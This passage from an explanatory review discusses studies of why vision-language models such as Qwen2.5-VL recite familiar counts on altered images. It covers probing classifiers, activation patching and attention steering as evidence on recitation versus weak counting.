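A more useful test is whether strengthening the visual signal corrects errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues strengthened internal features associated with the recoloured pictures and weakened those associated with the normal ones. At the best of five layers, this raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%, but it corrected only 14 of about 48 errors and caused three new ones.

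### Following the extra leg

The most direct evidence about recitation in counting comes from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which used 197 pairs of normal and altered images from VLMBias. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the altered ones. For 131 of the 138 subjects it had counted correctly, it gave the same answer after the alteration.

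Zhou and colleagues used ordinary counting photographs to train a classifier for each layer to read the count from the last position. Unlike Vo and colleagues' probe for leg counts, these classifiers therefore could not have learned to detect traces of image editing. When the model gave the usual number, they checked whether the true count had been readable in earlier layers. In 49.8% of these cases, an accurate classifier at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%, before the usual number replaced it in later layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 62.5%.

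This is the pattern to expect if the model registers the altered detail but recites the remembered answer anyway. However, one layer is enough to meet the criterion, so brief fluctuations may account for some cases. In the other half of the smaller model's default answers, the true count never became clearly readable at the last position, so some of those errors may come from poor counting.

The researchers also used activation patching, running Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a normal image while copying in the last position's activations from a run on the altered image. This had little effect until about layer 21 of 36. The largest jump came at layer 27, where patching raised the score for the true count relative to the usual count by 0.223, compared with 0.067 one layer earlier. Nearly all of the jump came from that layer's attention heads.

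However, the effect was small. Even at the final layer, where the copied list fully determines the answer, the average rise was only 0.301. The scores are logarithmic, so this multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If "four" had been 1,000 times as likely as "five", it would still be about 740 times as likely. The visual signal that begins to affect the answer at layer 27 is therefore weak. The experiment doesn't show what makes the remembered number so strong.

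### A readable count can go unused without a memory

Vo and colleagues' test with plain rectangles had already suggested that memory isn't the only reason a model fails to use a count that can be read from its internal numbers. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) gave four small VLMs pictures of one to nine objects, with no usual number to remember, on a white background. Classifiers could often read the right count from a model's internal numbers even when the model gave a wrong one. Moving those numbers towards the right count improved the answers, although the researchers needed to know the right count to choose the direction.

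Zhou and colleagues found that the usual number specifically becomes dominant in the later layers, which is stronger evidence of recitation than an unused count alone.

The picture itself seems to trigger that number. In *CounterCount*, replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the subject harder to recognise, and accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 4.3 points. The gain may be small because a leg or a feather can still reveal which animal it is.

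The models also attended less to the relevant parts of the image when they were wrong. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those parts received 35.2% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. But increasing that attention raised the average accuracy of 14 open models by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Either low attention explains only a few of the errors, or this way of increasing it is too crude to correct the rest.
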